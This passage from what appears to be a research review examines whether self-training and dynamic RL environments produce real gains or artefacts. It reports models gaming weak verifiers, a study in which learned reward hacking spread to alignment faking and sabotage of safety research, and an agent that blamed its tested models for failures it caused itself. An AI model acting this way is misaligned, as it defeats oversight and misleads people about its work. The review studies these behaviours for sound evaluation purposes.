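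Liu and colleagues estimated this quantity during training on Absolute Zero's three types of Python task. It fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising steadily, which they take as a sign that the loop wasn't producing richer material. They caution that the measure is new and that not all learnable structure helps with solving tasks. For example, memorising phrases the proposer often repeats would count as learning.

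Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turn a related idea into a stopping rule. After each round, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and answers. They then use it to score a text x by how hard its tokens are to predict:

ℓ(x) = −(1/|x|) Σₖ log M(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Here M is the small model, xₖ is the kth token and |x| is the number of tokens. The learnable information gain of round t is the average difficulty of its texts minus that of the previous round's texts, with both scored by the model trained on the previous round:

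C_t = mean ℓ(round t) − mean ℓ(round t − 1)

Suppose the small model's average is 1.20 on the texts it was trained on. If the new texts average 1.50, the gain is 0.30. If they average 1.21, the gain is 0.01. A gain near zero means the new round looks much like the last.

Despite its name, C_t measures only whether material is new, not whether it is useful. A round of random characters would score highly because it is very hard to predict, although the solver could learn nothing from it. The loop therefore needs a separate check on quality.

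Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In all six, accuracy on the MATH test rose, levelled off and then fell. C_t dropped below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Their rule stops training once C_t stays below that threshold for two consecutive rounds. The table compares this rule with stopping when accuracy on separate labelled problems stops improving. STaR and SPIN are older self-training methods.

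| Method | After 15 rounds | Stopped by C_t | Stopped by labelled problems | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 28.93 | 42.99 | 42.99 | 42.99 |
| STaR | 36.37 | 44.87 | 45.18 | 45.43 |
| SPIN | 37.41 | 46.61 | 47.55 | 47.55 |
| Absolute Zero | 41.58 | 47.22 | 48.11 | 48.27 |
| R-Zero | 44.32 | 47.86 | 48.62 | 48.74 |
| R-Diverse | 45.47 | 48.36 | 49.58 | 49.91 |
| Average | 39.01 | 46.32 | 47.01 | 47.15 |

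Stopping in time avoided an average loss of 7.3 points. Using labelled problems to decide when to stop worked slightly better than using C_t, so the main advantage of C_t is that it needs no labels. Most developers can obtain a few hundred test problems, and for them ordinary early stopping is the better choice.

R-Diverse also declined after its eighth round, so preventing repetition delays the decline but doesn't eliminate it. R-Zero peaked in the ninth round here, much later than in Li and colleagues' experiment with the same starting model. The number of useful rounds evidently depends on the training set-up, so a fixed limit copied from another project could be far too low or too high.

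As its accuracy declines, the model also finds fewer correct solutions. Wang and colleagues gave the plain loop's model 500 new problems and sampled eight answers to each. Between the fourth and fifteenth rounds, the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 75.4 to 55.6 percent, and the average number of distinct correct methods per problem fell from 2.64 to 1.41. They attribute this to new data that resembles the old, because each update then only makes the model's most likely answers more likely.

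They also offer a more general argument that a closed loop must run out. Let X be the ability the model is meant to acquire and Pₜ its weights at round t. If everything in the next round comes from the current model and random chance, then

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. In other words, processing what the model already contains can't add information about X. This is correct, but it doesn't prevent improvement. As Liu and colleagues point out, training can turn information that was too hard for the model to use into habits it can apply. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but a player who knows them still has much to learn. The inequality also doesn't cover loops with an outside check such as Python. The plain loop above checked answers against true ones, so its decline needs some other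 explanation.

Wang and colleagues built C_t into a training system called ATRI, which also gives more weight to questions and answers that the small model finds unusual. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average was 50.2 with neither feature, 51.3 with the weighting, 52.5 with the stopping rule and 53.6 with both. The extra computing was about 2 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. The measure needs care when the subject changes, because in a run that switched from mathematics to coding, the warning came two rounds after the peak until Wang and colleagues retrained the small model on coding data.

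Stopping preserves a gain but can't extend it. To improve the model further, Wang and colleagues added questions from open mathematics collections, discarded the supplied solutions, and had the model write its own. They chose questions that differed from the previous round's data and resembled the ones the model was getting wrong. This added another 2.1 points, bringing the average to 55.7. The only human input was the questions, which are much easier to collect than worked answers.

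Curricula with a strict data gate eventually need new material too. In Pu and colleagues' gated runs, fewer than 1 percent of proposed tasks were entering the pool late in training, and the solver stopped improving after about 440 steps. Letting in some of the rejected tasks didn't help, since the strictest gate gave the best final scores. They suggest periodically adding tasks from outside while still rejecting bad ones, but they haven't tested how many would be needed.

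## When does a higher score reflect the environment and not the model?

A model's score can rise for reasons other than a broader ability to solve problems. The model may have learned habits that help only in its training environments, become used to one scaffold, or learned to exploit a flaw in the verifier. Training may have brought out an ability it already had, or its developers may have improved the software around it. Some of these changes are useful, but they have different implications for unseen tasks.

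### Fitting the training environments

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 1,516 of LegoEnv's simulated business environments. They then tested it on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflows in applications that LegoEnv doesn't include.

| Training step | AutomationBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6 |
| 40 | 39.2 |
| 80 | 39.8 |
| 120 | 39.5 |
| 160 | 41.3 |
| 200 | 40.3 |
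| 240 | 38.3 |
| 252 | 40.3 |

The training success rate rose throughout the run. In the 980 environments that had needed no repair, for example, it went from 48 to 56 percent. But the AutomationBench score showed no clear trend after step 40. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model kept fitting its training environments after it had learned what transferred.

The outside gain is also small enough to be partly luck. At step 200, the trained model solved 65 tasks that the untrained model failed, and failed 53 that the untrained model solved. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. Jiang and colleagues compared nine tests of trained checkpoints with two tests of the untrained model, and only one of the 18 comparisons was significant at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce. Sixteen of the 18 favoured the trained model, but the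 comparisons share test runs, so they aren't independent. A developer could report a gain of 0.7 to 3.7 points, depending on the checkpoint.

Training may still be improving a model on other tasks after its score on one benchmark stops rising. Between steps 200 and 240, the AutomationBench score fell by about two points, but the scores on MCP-Mark and BFCL, two outside tests of tool use, rose by 1.9 and 1.6 points. These differences are small, and they don't establish whether the later training still helped with some kinds of task.

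Successes on hard training tasks can also mislead. The training set included 220 environments that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts, and during training the model solved 48 of them at least once. These successes may reflect extra attempts rather than a new ability, because the model had 16 more tries at each environment. If its true chance of solving a task is 3 percent, it will fail all eight of the first attempts 78 percent of the time, and then have a 39 percent chance of at least one success in the next 16 without learning anything. More than half of the 48 first successes came during the first of two passes through the training set, which fits luck at least as well as steady learning.

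A model can also learn a habit that works in every training environment but fails on other tasks. Every request in LegoEnv requires the model to change at least one record, so nothing in training rewards it for declining to act. After two weaker models learned to imitate successful attempts in these environments, their scores on a BFCL test of declining irrelevant function calls fell by 8.2 and 5.2 points. New LegoEnv tasks would not reveal the problem, because they also always require an action. The harm in this case came from imitation, while reinforcement learning left Qwen3.8-27B's score on the same test almost unchanged.

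### Fitting the scaffold

*Playing with Fire* (ICML 2026) tests whether gains persist when the scaffold changes. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and must infer them from hints. The paper's three scaffolds differ in how much of the game state they show and how much reasoning they leave to the model.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained under the more informative scaffolds made large gains with them, but the gains did not carry over to a held-out scaffold that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training under one scaffold could even make the model worse under another it had trained with. After similar training, a 120-billion-parameter model improved under every held-out scaffold.

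The study attributes the difference to how well each model knew Hanabi beforehand. This is plausible, because a model that already understands the game can learn to play it better, while one that doesn't may learn only how to use the information on the screen. But the models also differ in size. Teaching the small model the game and then repeating the experiment would help separate the two explanations.

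Training still helped the small model in a way its score on the new scaffold didn't show. The researchers built FIREWORKS, a set of 10,000 exercises in working out what players can know about hidden cards. The model almost never solved these exercises on a single try. After training on them, it solved 37 percent of hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi at least once in eight tries, up from 15 percent, and further Hanabi training raised this to 61 percent. Its attempts also became longer, so part of this gain may come from writing out more reasoning.

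The researchers then rewarded the model for tracking cards and rating moves at the same time. A model with prior FIREWORKS training reached the same reward as a model without it in about half as many steps, even though its card-tracking skill had not transferred directly to a new scaffold. A developer who tested only for immediate transfer would have missed this benefit. FIREWORKS training also takes compute, so the saving matters most when several later training runs can start from it.

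The choice of comparison matters when evaluating software-repair models. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified under four scaffolds. The table shows two of these models, both trained to imitate successful attempts recorded under the OpenHands scaffold, so the results are evidence about fine-tuning in general, not reinforcement learning in particular.

| Scaffold | SWE-Lego: before | SWE-Lego: after | Nebius: before | Nebius: after |
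|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (used in training) | 29.0 | 52.6 | 25.2 | 49.7 |
| Claude Code | 23.2 | 44.2 | 26.8 | 46.0 |
| OpenCode | 18.4 | 8.4 | 27.6 | 35.8 |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0 | 37.6 | 14.0 | 20.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise how far the trained models' scores drop outside OpenHands. The Nebius model, for example, scores 29 points lower under mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines of code. But the untrained model also did badly there. The trained models scored higher than the untrained ones under the same scaffold in five of the six new combinations. The average gain outside OpenHands was 13.5 points for SWE-Lego and 11.3 for Nebius, about half the gain inside it.

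The exception is SWE-Lego under OpenCode, where training more than halved the score. OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. The model may have been just as good at repairing code, but the failure still matters to anyone who wants to use it with OpenCode.

Training on a mixture of formats did not solve the problem. Another model trained that way scored 50.8 percent under Claude Code but only 26.2 percent under OpenCode and 15.6 percent under mini-swe-agent. OpenForgeRL got better results from training under several scaffolds, but tested the model under those same scaffolds. Training under the scaffold that people will use may matter more than training under a variety of scaffolds.

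Researchers can also blame the scaffold too quickly. Xi and colleagues attributed BabyAI's poor transfer to its list of valid actions, but two students, Liu and Sjoqvist, tested that explanation with a smaller model and found no sign of dependence on the list.

Developers sometimes want a model to fit a particular harness. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*, one reason coding agents keep improving is that developers train models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to use the developers' own harnesses. The whole gain is useful to people who use the model only in that harness, but it is misleading for a developer to present it as better coding in general.

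### Exploiting the verifier

A model can sometimes meet a verifier's conditions without doing the task. For example, if a sorting verifier checks only that the numbers in the answer are in ascending order, it accepts an empty list or 1, 2, 3 for any input array. GRPO makes such answers more likely because they earn the full reward.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found such a case with Dafny, a programming language that can prove a program meets a written specification. In the first experiments, the share of reward that the models earned for verified programs rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. But the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Dafny's proofs were sound, but the specifications didn't fully describe what the programs were meant to do.

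Tan then removed vulnerable and underspecified tasks and trained a model that could revise its programs over several turns using the verifier's feedback. Its success rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. The tasks and the training both changed, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much of the first gain was false. Still, the later result is much better evidence of progress in writing verified programs.

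New tasks with the same kind of weak specification would not have exposed the problem, because the same tricks would work on them. Tasks with sound specifications would have exposed it, but the result might have looked like ordinary poor transfer. Reading a sample of successful answers is a simple way to tell whether the model relied on these tricks.

A model that learns to exploit a verifier can also misbehave on unrelated tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments they knew were vulnerable. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. For example, it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, or tried to sabotage safety research.

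This is harmful transfer to unseen tasks, and a test that measures only ability would miss it. Ordinary safety training on chats improved the model's behaviour in chats but not reliably in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the spread, even though the model continued to cheat. The experiment shows that such habits can spread, but not how often they do in ordinary training, because it made cheating unusually easy to learn.

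Developers can catch some weak verifiers before training. Jiang and colleagues required each LegoEnv verifier to reject the untouched records and accept a reference solution. Each positive requirement also had to fail when some step of that solution was missing. These checks remove requirements that test nothing, but a verifier that passes them may still accept a wrong solution.

They also miss verifiers that are too strict. Among the 1,324 environments in which every attempt by the teacher model failed, 52 percent had a verifier that required something found in neither the request nor the business rules. Another 23 percent had missing or inconsistent records or tools. Repairs made more of the environments solvable. The teacher's weights had not changed, so the whole improvement came from the environments.

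### Drawing out what was already there

Reinforcement learning can also make a model use an existing ability more often without teaching it a new one. Evidence for this comes from training with rewards that don't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 with random rewards.

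A random reward shouldn't teach a model anything on average. If the advantage A doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the expected update is

E[A · ∇ log π] = E[A] · E[∇ log π] = 0

The first average is zero because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The second is zero because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so raising some must lower others.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how much the model changes in a single update. With a typical setting, an update stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches this limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and over many random updates the model does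 more of what it already tended to do. When they removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced the gain.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing Python code, even though it couldn't run the code, and its answers were more accurate when it did so. After training with uninformative rewards, the share of its answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent. Models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained nothing from the same rewards.

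Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation: the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. The Qwen model's rate fell to zero on a set of problems published after its release. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved its performance, but random and wrong rewards did not reliably do so.

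Both explanations can be true, because recalling a known problem is one of the habits that training can make more common. The arithmetic experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't improve reasoning in general. But it doesn't show that memory accounts for the whole gain on MATH-500, because long calculations differ from competition problems in ways other than being new to the model. *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (December 2025) also found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, and argues that this can help even without contamination. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, however, rewards unrelated to correctness did not improve reasoning outside the training task.

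Some apparent gains may come from understated starting scores. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) found that several reinforcement learning papers had reported starting scores well below what the same models achieved in better-run tests. A model that learns to put its answer where the marking program expects it can then seem to have learned mathematics. The conflicting ACPBench starting scores for the same base model suggest how large this effect can be.

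Users still get more right answers when training brings out an existing ability. But the higher score is weak evidence that the environment taught the model anything, because a much worse environment might have had the same effect. This matters for several comparisons of training environments, which rely on Qwen models and well-known mathematics tests. For example, in Zhao and colleagues' study, training on Python tasks that the model wrote itself helped a Qwen2.5 coding model much more than a Llama model. That doesn't prove that the Qwen gain came from existing habits, but results on fresh problems or several model families would be better evidence of what an environment teaches.

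### Improvement outside the weights

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and either can improve. Jiang and colleagues happened to measure both. An early version of their software kept the model's actions from previous turns but dropped the reasoning behind them. A later version kept the reasoning too. The table gives AutomationBench scores with each version.

| Qwen3.8-27B | Earlier reasoning dropped | Earlier reasoning kept |
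|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 37.6 |
| After 200 steps | 38.5 | 40.3 |

Keeping the reasoning raised the untrained model's score by 5.3 points, almost twice as much as reinforcement learning did under the same software. Anyone who compared the untrained model under the old software with the trained model under the new software would find an 8.0-point gain and might credit all of it to training.

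The gain from training also depended on the software, and was 6.2 points when the software dropped the model's reasoning and 2.7 when it kept the reasoning. Training may have partly made up for the missing reasoning, although the model had trained with its reasoning kept. Each score with reasoning dropped comes from a single test, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

Larger changes to a scaffold can have larger effects. Tan built a scaffold for Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs. It splits a proof into smaller goals and uses the checker's error messages to repair failed steps. With the same model, the success rate on a pilot set rose from 46.2 percent with direct repair to 69.2 percent with the full scaffold. On a larger benchmark, breaking down whole tasks and revising the proofs solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

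Written notes can also help. Advice from EnvHarness's wrapped environments raised ALFWorld scores without changing the model's weights. All of these are real improvements to the whole system, but they disappear if a user runs the same model without the notes or the scaffold.

Published results often combine gains from the model with gains from its environment. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete freelance projects well enough for a paying client to accept. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from the models.

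Developers can sometimes train a model to keep an improvement that first came from the scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues found that asking two fine-tuned models to write a plan before repairing code raised their scores by 1.8 to 2.4 points. They then trained a model on 576 successful attempts recorded under Claude Code, each of which began with a plan. The trained model also improved under other scaffolds, so it had learned something about planning that didn't depend on Claude Code.

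### What changing the tasks does

Making an environment dynamic affects each of these problems differently. The table is mostly an inference from how the environments work, since no study here measured all five problems.

| Reason for the higher score | Likely effect of changing the tasks |
|---|---|
| Fitting the training environments | Reduces memorising of particular tasks, but not habits that pay in every task |
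| Fitting the scaffold | None, unless the interface changes too |
| Exploiting the verifier | Often makes it worse |
| Drawing out existing abilities | Little at first, but harder tasks may require new skills |
| Improvement outside the weights | None, unless the system also gives the model its notes |

Fresh tasks stop a model from relying on remembered answers, but they usually share a template and an interface. A million new LegoEnv requests would not teach a model when to decline if they all required changing a record. Self-generated tasks can help if the proposer keeps finding new kinds of problem, but if it repeats the same few, as R-Zero's did, the model may fit an even narrower set of tasks than a fixed collection would have provided.

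Addressing scaffold dependence requires changing what the model sees or how it acts. Making the tasks harder without changing the interface doesn't address it. EnvHarness's wrappers can make such changes, and Liu and colleagues found that adding random text to observations improved transfer even in a static environment.

Adaptive difficulty can make a flawed verifier more harmful. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, while a trick that fools the verifier always works. On average, the trick earns

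1 − p

more than an honest attempt. The advantage is only 0.1 on tasks the model solves 90 percent of the time, but 0.5 on those it solves half the time. An environment that keeps making tasks harder therefore keeps making the trick more attractive. Under a rule like that of Zeng and colleagues, a model that had found a universal trick would also pass every check and climb through the levels without limit. The rising difficulty would look like excellent progress.

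A self-generated environment adds the risk that the proposer writes faulty tasks as well as hard ones. Zhao and colleagues' reward gives some protection, since the proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always passes. But a task would look ideally difficult if the solver could pass it with a trick that works half the time. Rewarding agreement instead of using a verifier doesn't solve the problem, since it also led to collapse in Pu and colleagues' ungated runs. However, an environment that responds to failures can also help its builders find faults, as happened with LegoEnv's repairs.

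Training that matches task difficulty to the model may at first favour existing abilities, because a task the model solves half the time is one it can already do. As the difficulty rises, the environment may reach tasks that the starting model could almost never solve, and success on those is better evidence of learning. Fresh problems also reduce the risk of contamination, but only in tests that use them. A model trained on newly generated tasks may still have seen MATH-500 during pretraining.

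Records of past mistakes affect the last row only if the solver can read them. DiagEvo uses its records to write new training questions, so anything learned from them ends up in the solver's weights, but EnvHarness's written advice stays in the prompt.

### A benchmark tie and a gap in real work

Such problems are hard to diagnose from scores alone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest current models, roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found a large gap between the two. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

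The work scores measure the share of requirements that a model's output meets, judged by the same standards as a human employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the previous leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 percent. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, even though its own set-up had caused them.

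A gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores and its usefulness would not by itself show that its training suited benchmarks better than real work. Hong and colleagues mention training to the benchmark as one reason why scores and usefulness can diverge, but they also point out that many benchmarks measure progress against older AI systems, not human performance, and include only tasks that are easy to grade. Those two reasons can apply even if nothing went wrong in training.

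Models with similar scores on a single index can also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164, but trailed it on the software-engineering part by 164 to 167. If GPT-6 Astra's successor has a similar profile, and Epoch's tasks depend more on software skills than the overall index does, a gap could appear even if every benchmark score reflects a real and general ability.

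A model's score also depends on the kind of work tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Epoch's tasks may therefore reveal a weakness in certain kinds of work rather than a general failure to apply what the model has learned.

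Finally, the two models come from different companies and differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning and the scaffolds they were trained with. The comparison doesn't control for these differences, so the 17-point gap could arise because GPT-6.2 Astra was trained too narrowly on benchmark-like tasks, or because Fable 5.2 had more training in planning research.

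## What experiment would tell a real gain from an artefact of the environment?

To show that a gain is real, an experiment needs tests that stay the same throughout training, and comparison runs that each remove one possible explanation for the gain. Training reward can't replace these, because in a dynamic environment it changes with the tasks as well as the model.

### Why training reward misleads

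DARC (Fan et al.) models the chance of success as a function of only the gap between the model's ability, φ, and the task's difficulty, τ. If the environment raises τ as fast as φ rises, the success rate stays level however much the model learns. If φ stays at 5 while τ falls from 5 to 4, the success rate rises from 50 to 73 percent, although the model has learned nothing.

In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains a question writer and a search agent together, the agent's success rate dipped during training. The paper takes the dip as evidence that the writer had learned to set harder questions, which is plausible, but the rate would also fall if the agent got worse or the questions became faulty. *π-Play* (2026) rules out a change in the solver by testing an unchanging copy of it, which scored 57.1 on questions from step 50 of training and 45.1 on questions from step 150. The questions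 must therefore have changed, but wrong reference answers would also lower the score, so a sample of those answers needs to be checked.

Training reward can be misleading even when the tasks are fixed. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Question Begets Question*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed set of about 5,000 generated mathematics problems. Its training reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.54, but its score on recent competition problems never passed 12.4 percent. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar gap between training reward and test performance in LegoEnv.

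### A frozen test for each level of "unseen"

The remedy is to set aside a fixed test set for each of the five levels before training starts and score the model on all five at regular intervals. In the sorting example, if only the score on new arrays of familiar length rises, the model has learned something narrow. If the scores on longer arrays and multiplication rise but the score on sorting with a tool doesn't, the scaffold is probably the obstacle.

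Developers also need separate tasks for making decisions. If they pick the best of many checkpoints by its test score, luck will make that checkpoint look better than it is. *CoTrace* (2026), which improves a model and its scaffold together, reserves 102 tasks for deciding which scaffold changes to keep and uses 100 others for reinforcement learning. It then tests the result on two outside benchmarks used for neither purpose.

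The same rule applies when a task writer's reward depends on a test. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward a teacher for its student's progress on real hard problems. That is a sensible training target, but those problems can no longer serve as the final test.

### Replaying the recorded tasks

The hardest question to settle is whether the tasks need to adapt to the model that trains on them. Researchers could save every task from a dynamic run, then train one fresh copy of the starting model on those tasks in their original order, a second on the same tasks shuffled, and a third on a well-filtered fixed set from another source.

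| Result on the frozen tests | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The live run beats the ordered replay | Tasks teach more when they respond to the learner |
| The ordered replay beats the shuffled one | Order matters, but developers could set it in advance |
| The shuffled replay beats the other fixed set | The dynamic run produced better tasks, which still work when frozen |
| All four runs tie | Changing the tasks gained nothing |

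The ordered replay works because two copies of a model soon diverge. They sample different answers and improve at different speeds, so a task that suited the live model may reach the fresh copy too early or too late.

A looser version records only the difficulty levels. In the sorting case, the fresh copy would get new arrays on the same schedule of lengths as the live model. Another copy could get the same overall mix of lengths, held constant throughout training. These runs would show whether a preset schedule is enough, without relying on particular arrays.

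Psychologists call a design like the replay "yoked", because one learner's experience is tied to another's behaviour. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied it to rewards. In each of eight pairs, two copies of a small Qwen model played a two-turn game. One earned rewards for its own answers, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. When both then learned a new task, the copy that had controlled its rewards improved by 4.02 points more on average, and it did better in every pair. Because the twins had also practised different answers, Schulz ran a second experiment in which both trained on identical answers. The copy whose rewards depended on the answers again learned faster.

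This result shows that an ordinary test can miss an effect of training. On two of the four targets in the new task, the copies with control started behind their twins but learned faster. A thorough replay experiment would therefore also measure how quickly each model learns something new. The result doesn't predict how a replay of tasks would turn out, since the game has only four possible answer sequences and the twins differed in rewards, not tasks.

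No study appears to have run the full replay control in reinforcement learning on a language model. Bao and colleagues come closest. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5-mini wrote variations on problems that the current model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, and the model trained on 300 of them. Another copy of the model trained on the same 6,000 problems in random order, with the same number of updates. On 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, the model trained in the original order scored 16.46 percent, and the one trained in random order scored 14.44 percent.

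The model with the original order appears to be the live run and not a fresh copy, so the gap could come from the order of the problems or from how well they matched the learner. The gap is also only about 1.2 of the 60 problems, and each kind of model was trained only once. After 2,400 of the 3,000 updates, the model with shuffled problems was slightly ahead, at 13.79 percent to 13.58. Two other live runs, which built their problems from harder or more mixed starting problems, finished at 11.35 and 11.91 percent, so adapting problems to the model did not guarantee a better result than a good fixed set.

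Other studies have run parts of the control. Dineen and colleagues trained fresh models on questions saved from a self-generated run, but they filtered the questions first and didn't compare different question orders. *SpatialEvo* (2026) saved about 20,000 questions with answers from its live training and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored 43.9 on a test of spatial reasoning, compared with 46.3 for the live run, but the switch from reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning could explain the difference.

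The evidence on order alone is mixed. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model scored 43.88 percent on a mathematics test after training on examples sorted from simple to complex, and 44.00 percent after training on them in random order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that order did help in pretraining. It shuffled the data that an ordered run had used up to its best checkpoint and trained a new model on it. The new model beat one trained on randomly ordered data from the full range of difficulty, but it did not beat the ordered run.

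A more common control freezes part of the system. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), freezing both the proposer and the solver that gives it feedback lowered the score by 3.2 points. In a Stanford course report, Saraiya trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on number puzzles and kept updating an estimate of which ones it was ready to learn from. The model's single-try score was 7.5 points higher than with an estimate frozen at the start. But as with SCOPE's frozen proposer, freezing the estimate early also stops the tasks from getting harder. A replay keeps the harder tasks, so it is a fairer test of whether the environment's response to the model matters.

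### Ruling out other explanations

The runs should match on compute, because the EnvHarness comparison showed that equal training steps don't mean equal compute. Liu and colleagues gave SPADE and its fixed baselines 400 training iterations each. In the experiments with games, however, SPADE's solver attempted each environment 64 times without a hint and another 16 times with one, to calculate the designer's reward. Those extra attempts increase the number of attempts by 25 percent, not counting the compute used to write the environments.

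Replays make it harder to count the resources each method uses, because they reuse tasks that the live run has already written and selected. Comparing methods at an equal number of training attempts shows which tasks improve the model more, while comparing them at equal total resources shows which method is more efficient. Both comparisons are worth reporting.

To test whether a gain depends on the training scaffold, researchers can run the trained and untrained models under both that scaffold and a new one. A gain that disappears under the new scaffold reflects a fit to the old one. Researchers should change only one thing at a time, because scaffolds themselves have large effects on scores. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6-SOL's average best score on a set of text games rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when the scaffold was changed from OpenCode to Codex.

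Rescoring the same saved answers with a second, independently built verifier tests for exploits. A real gain should mostly survive, while one that relies on a flaw in the original verifier should shrink or vanish. Running a very simple program through the environment can also expose a flaw before training. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports that a keyword-matching program got a perfect score on an early version of the benchmark because the prompts leaked the answers. After the leak was fixed, the program scored 0.296.

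If a system keeps notes, researchers should also test it without them. Any advantage that remains must come from the weights. Schulz cleared the prompt, reset the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and rescaled some weights without changing the model's answers, so that differences in scale couldn't affect later learning.

A model can fail such a test because of the training method, even if the tasks were good. *SE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model absorbs new knowledge into its weights. Absolute Zero's method failed, but supervised fine-tuning on similar self-written tasks succeeded, so the obstacle was the training method.

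The experiment should also retest the starting model. Bao and colleagues report that their model's success rate on 499 difficult problems rose from 0 to 5.3 percent. They chose those problems because the starting model had failed every sampled attempt, so part of the gain may come from extra tries alone, as with LegoEnv's hardest environments.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with good controls, chance can produce a difference between two runs. If a model answers n independent questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

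√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 60 questions and 50 percent accuracy, this is 6.5 points, so about a third of such scores will be more than 6.5 points from the model's true accuracy. For the difference between two independent runs with similar accuracy, it is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 600 tasks and accuracy near 39 percent, as in LegoEnv's main test, the standard error of the difference between two independent accuracy measurements is 2.8 points. A difference would need to be about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5 percent level, and LegoEnv's headline gain from reinforcement learning was 2.7 points.

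Pairing makes the comparison more precise. When both models attempt the same tasks, those that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference. If the trained model alone solves b tasks and the untrained model alone solves c, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

√(b + c) / n

LegoEnv's counts of 65 and 53 give a difference of 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.8. At this rate of disagreement, a paired test would need about 2,100 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 2.7 points. An unpaired test would need about 5,100 tasks for each model.

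Repeated attempts at the same questions can reduce the standard error of a score by less than their number suggests. Suppose a model attempts each of 60 questions 16 times and gets half of its answers right. If it has an even chance on every question, the standard error falls from 6.5 points with one attempt per question to 1.6 points with 16. If it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, the standard error stays at 6.5 points, because the repeats add no information about other questions.

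A longer test also can't remove the variation between training runs. The mathematics scores of the three CompassPlay runs described earlier had a standard deviation of 2.87 points. At that level, the difference in score between one run of each method has a standard error of 4.1 points from training variation alone. Three runs of each method reduce it to 2.3 points, and eight reduce it to 1.4.

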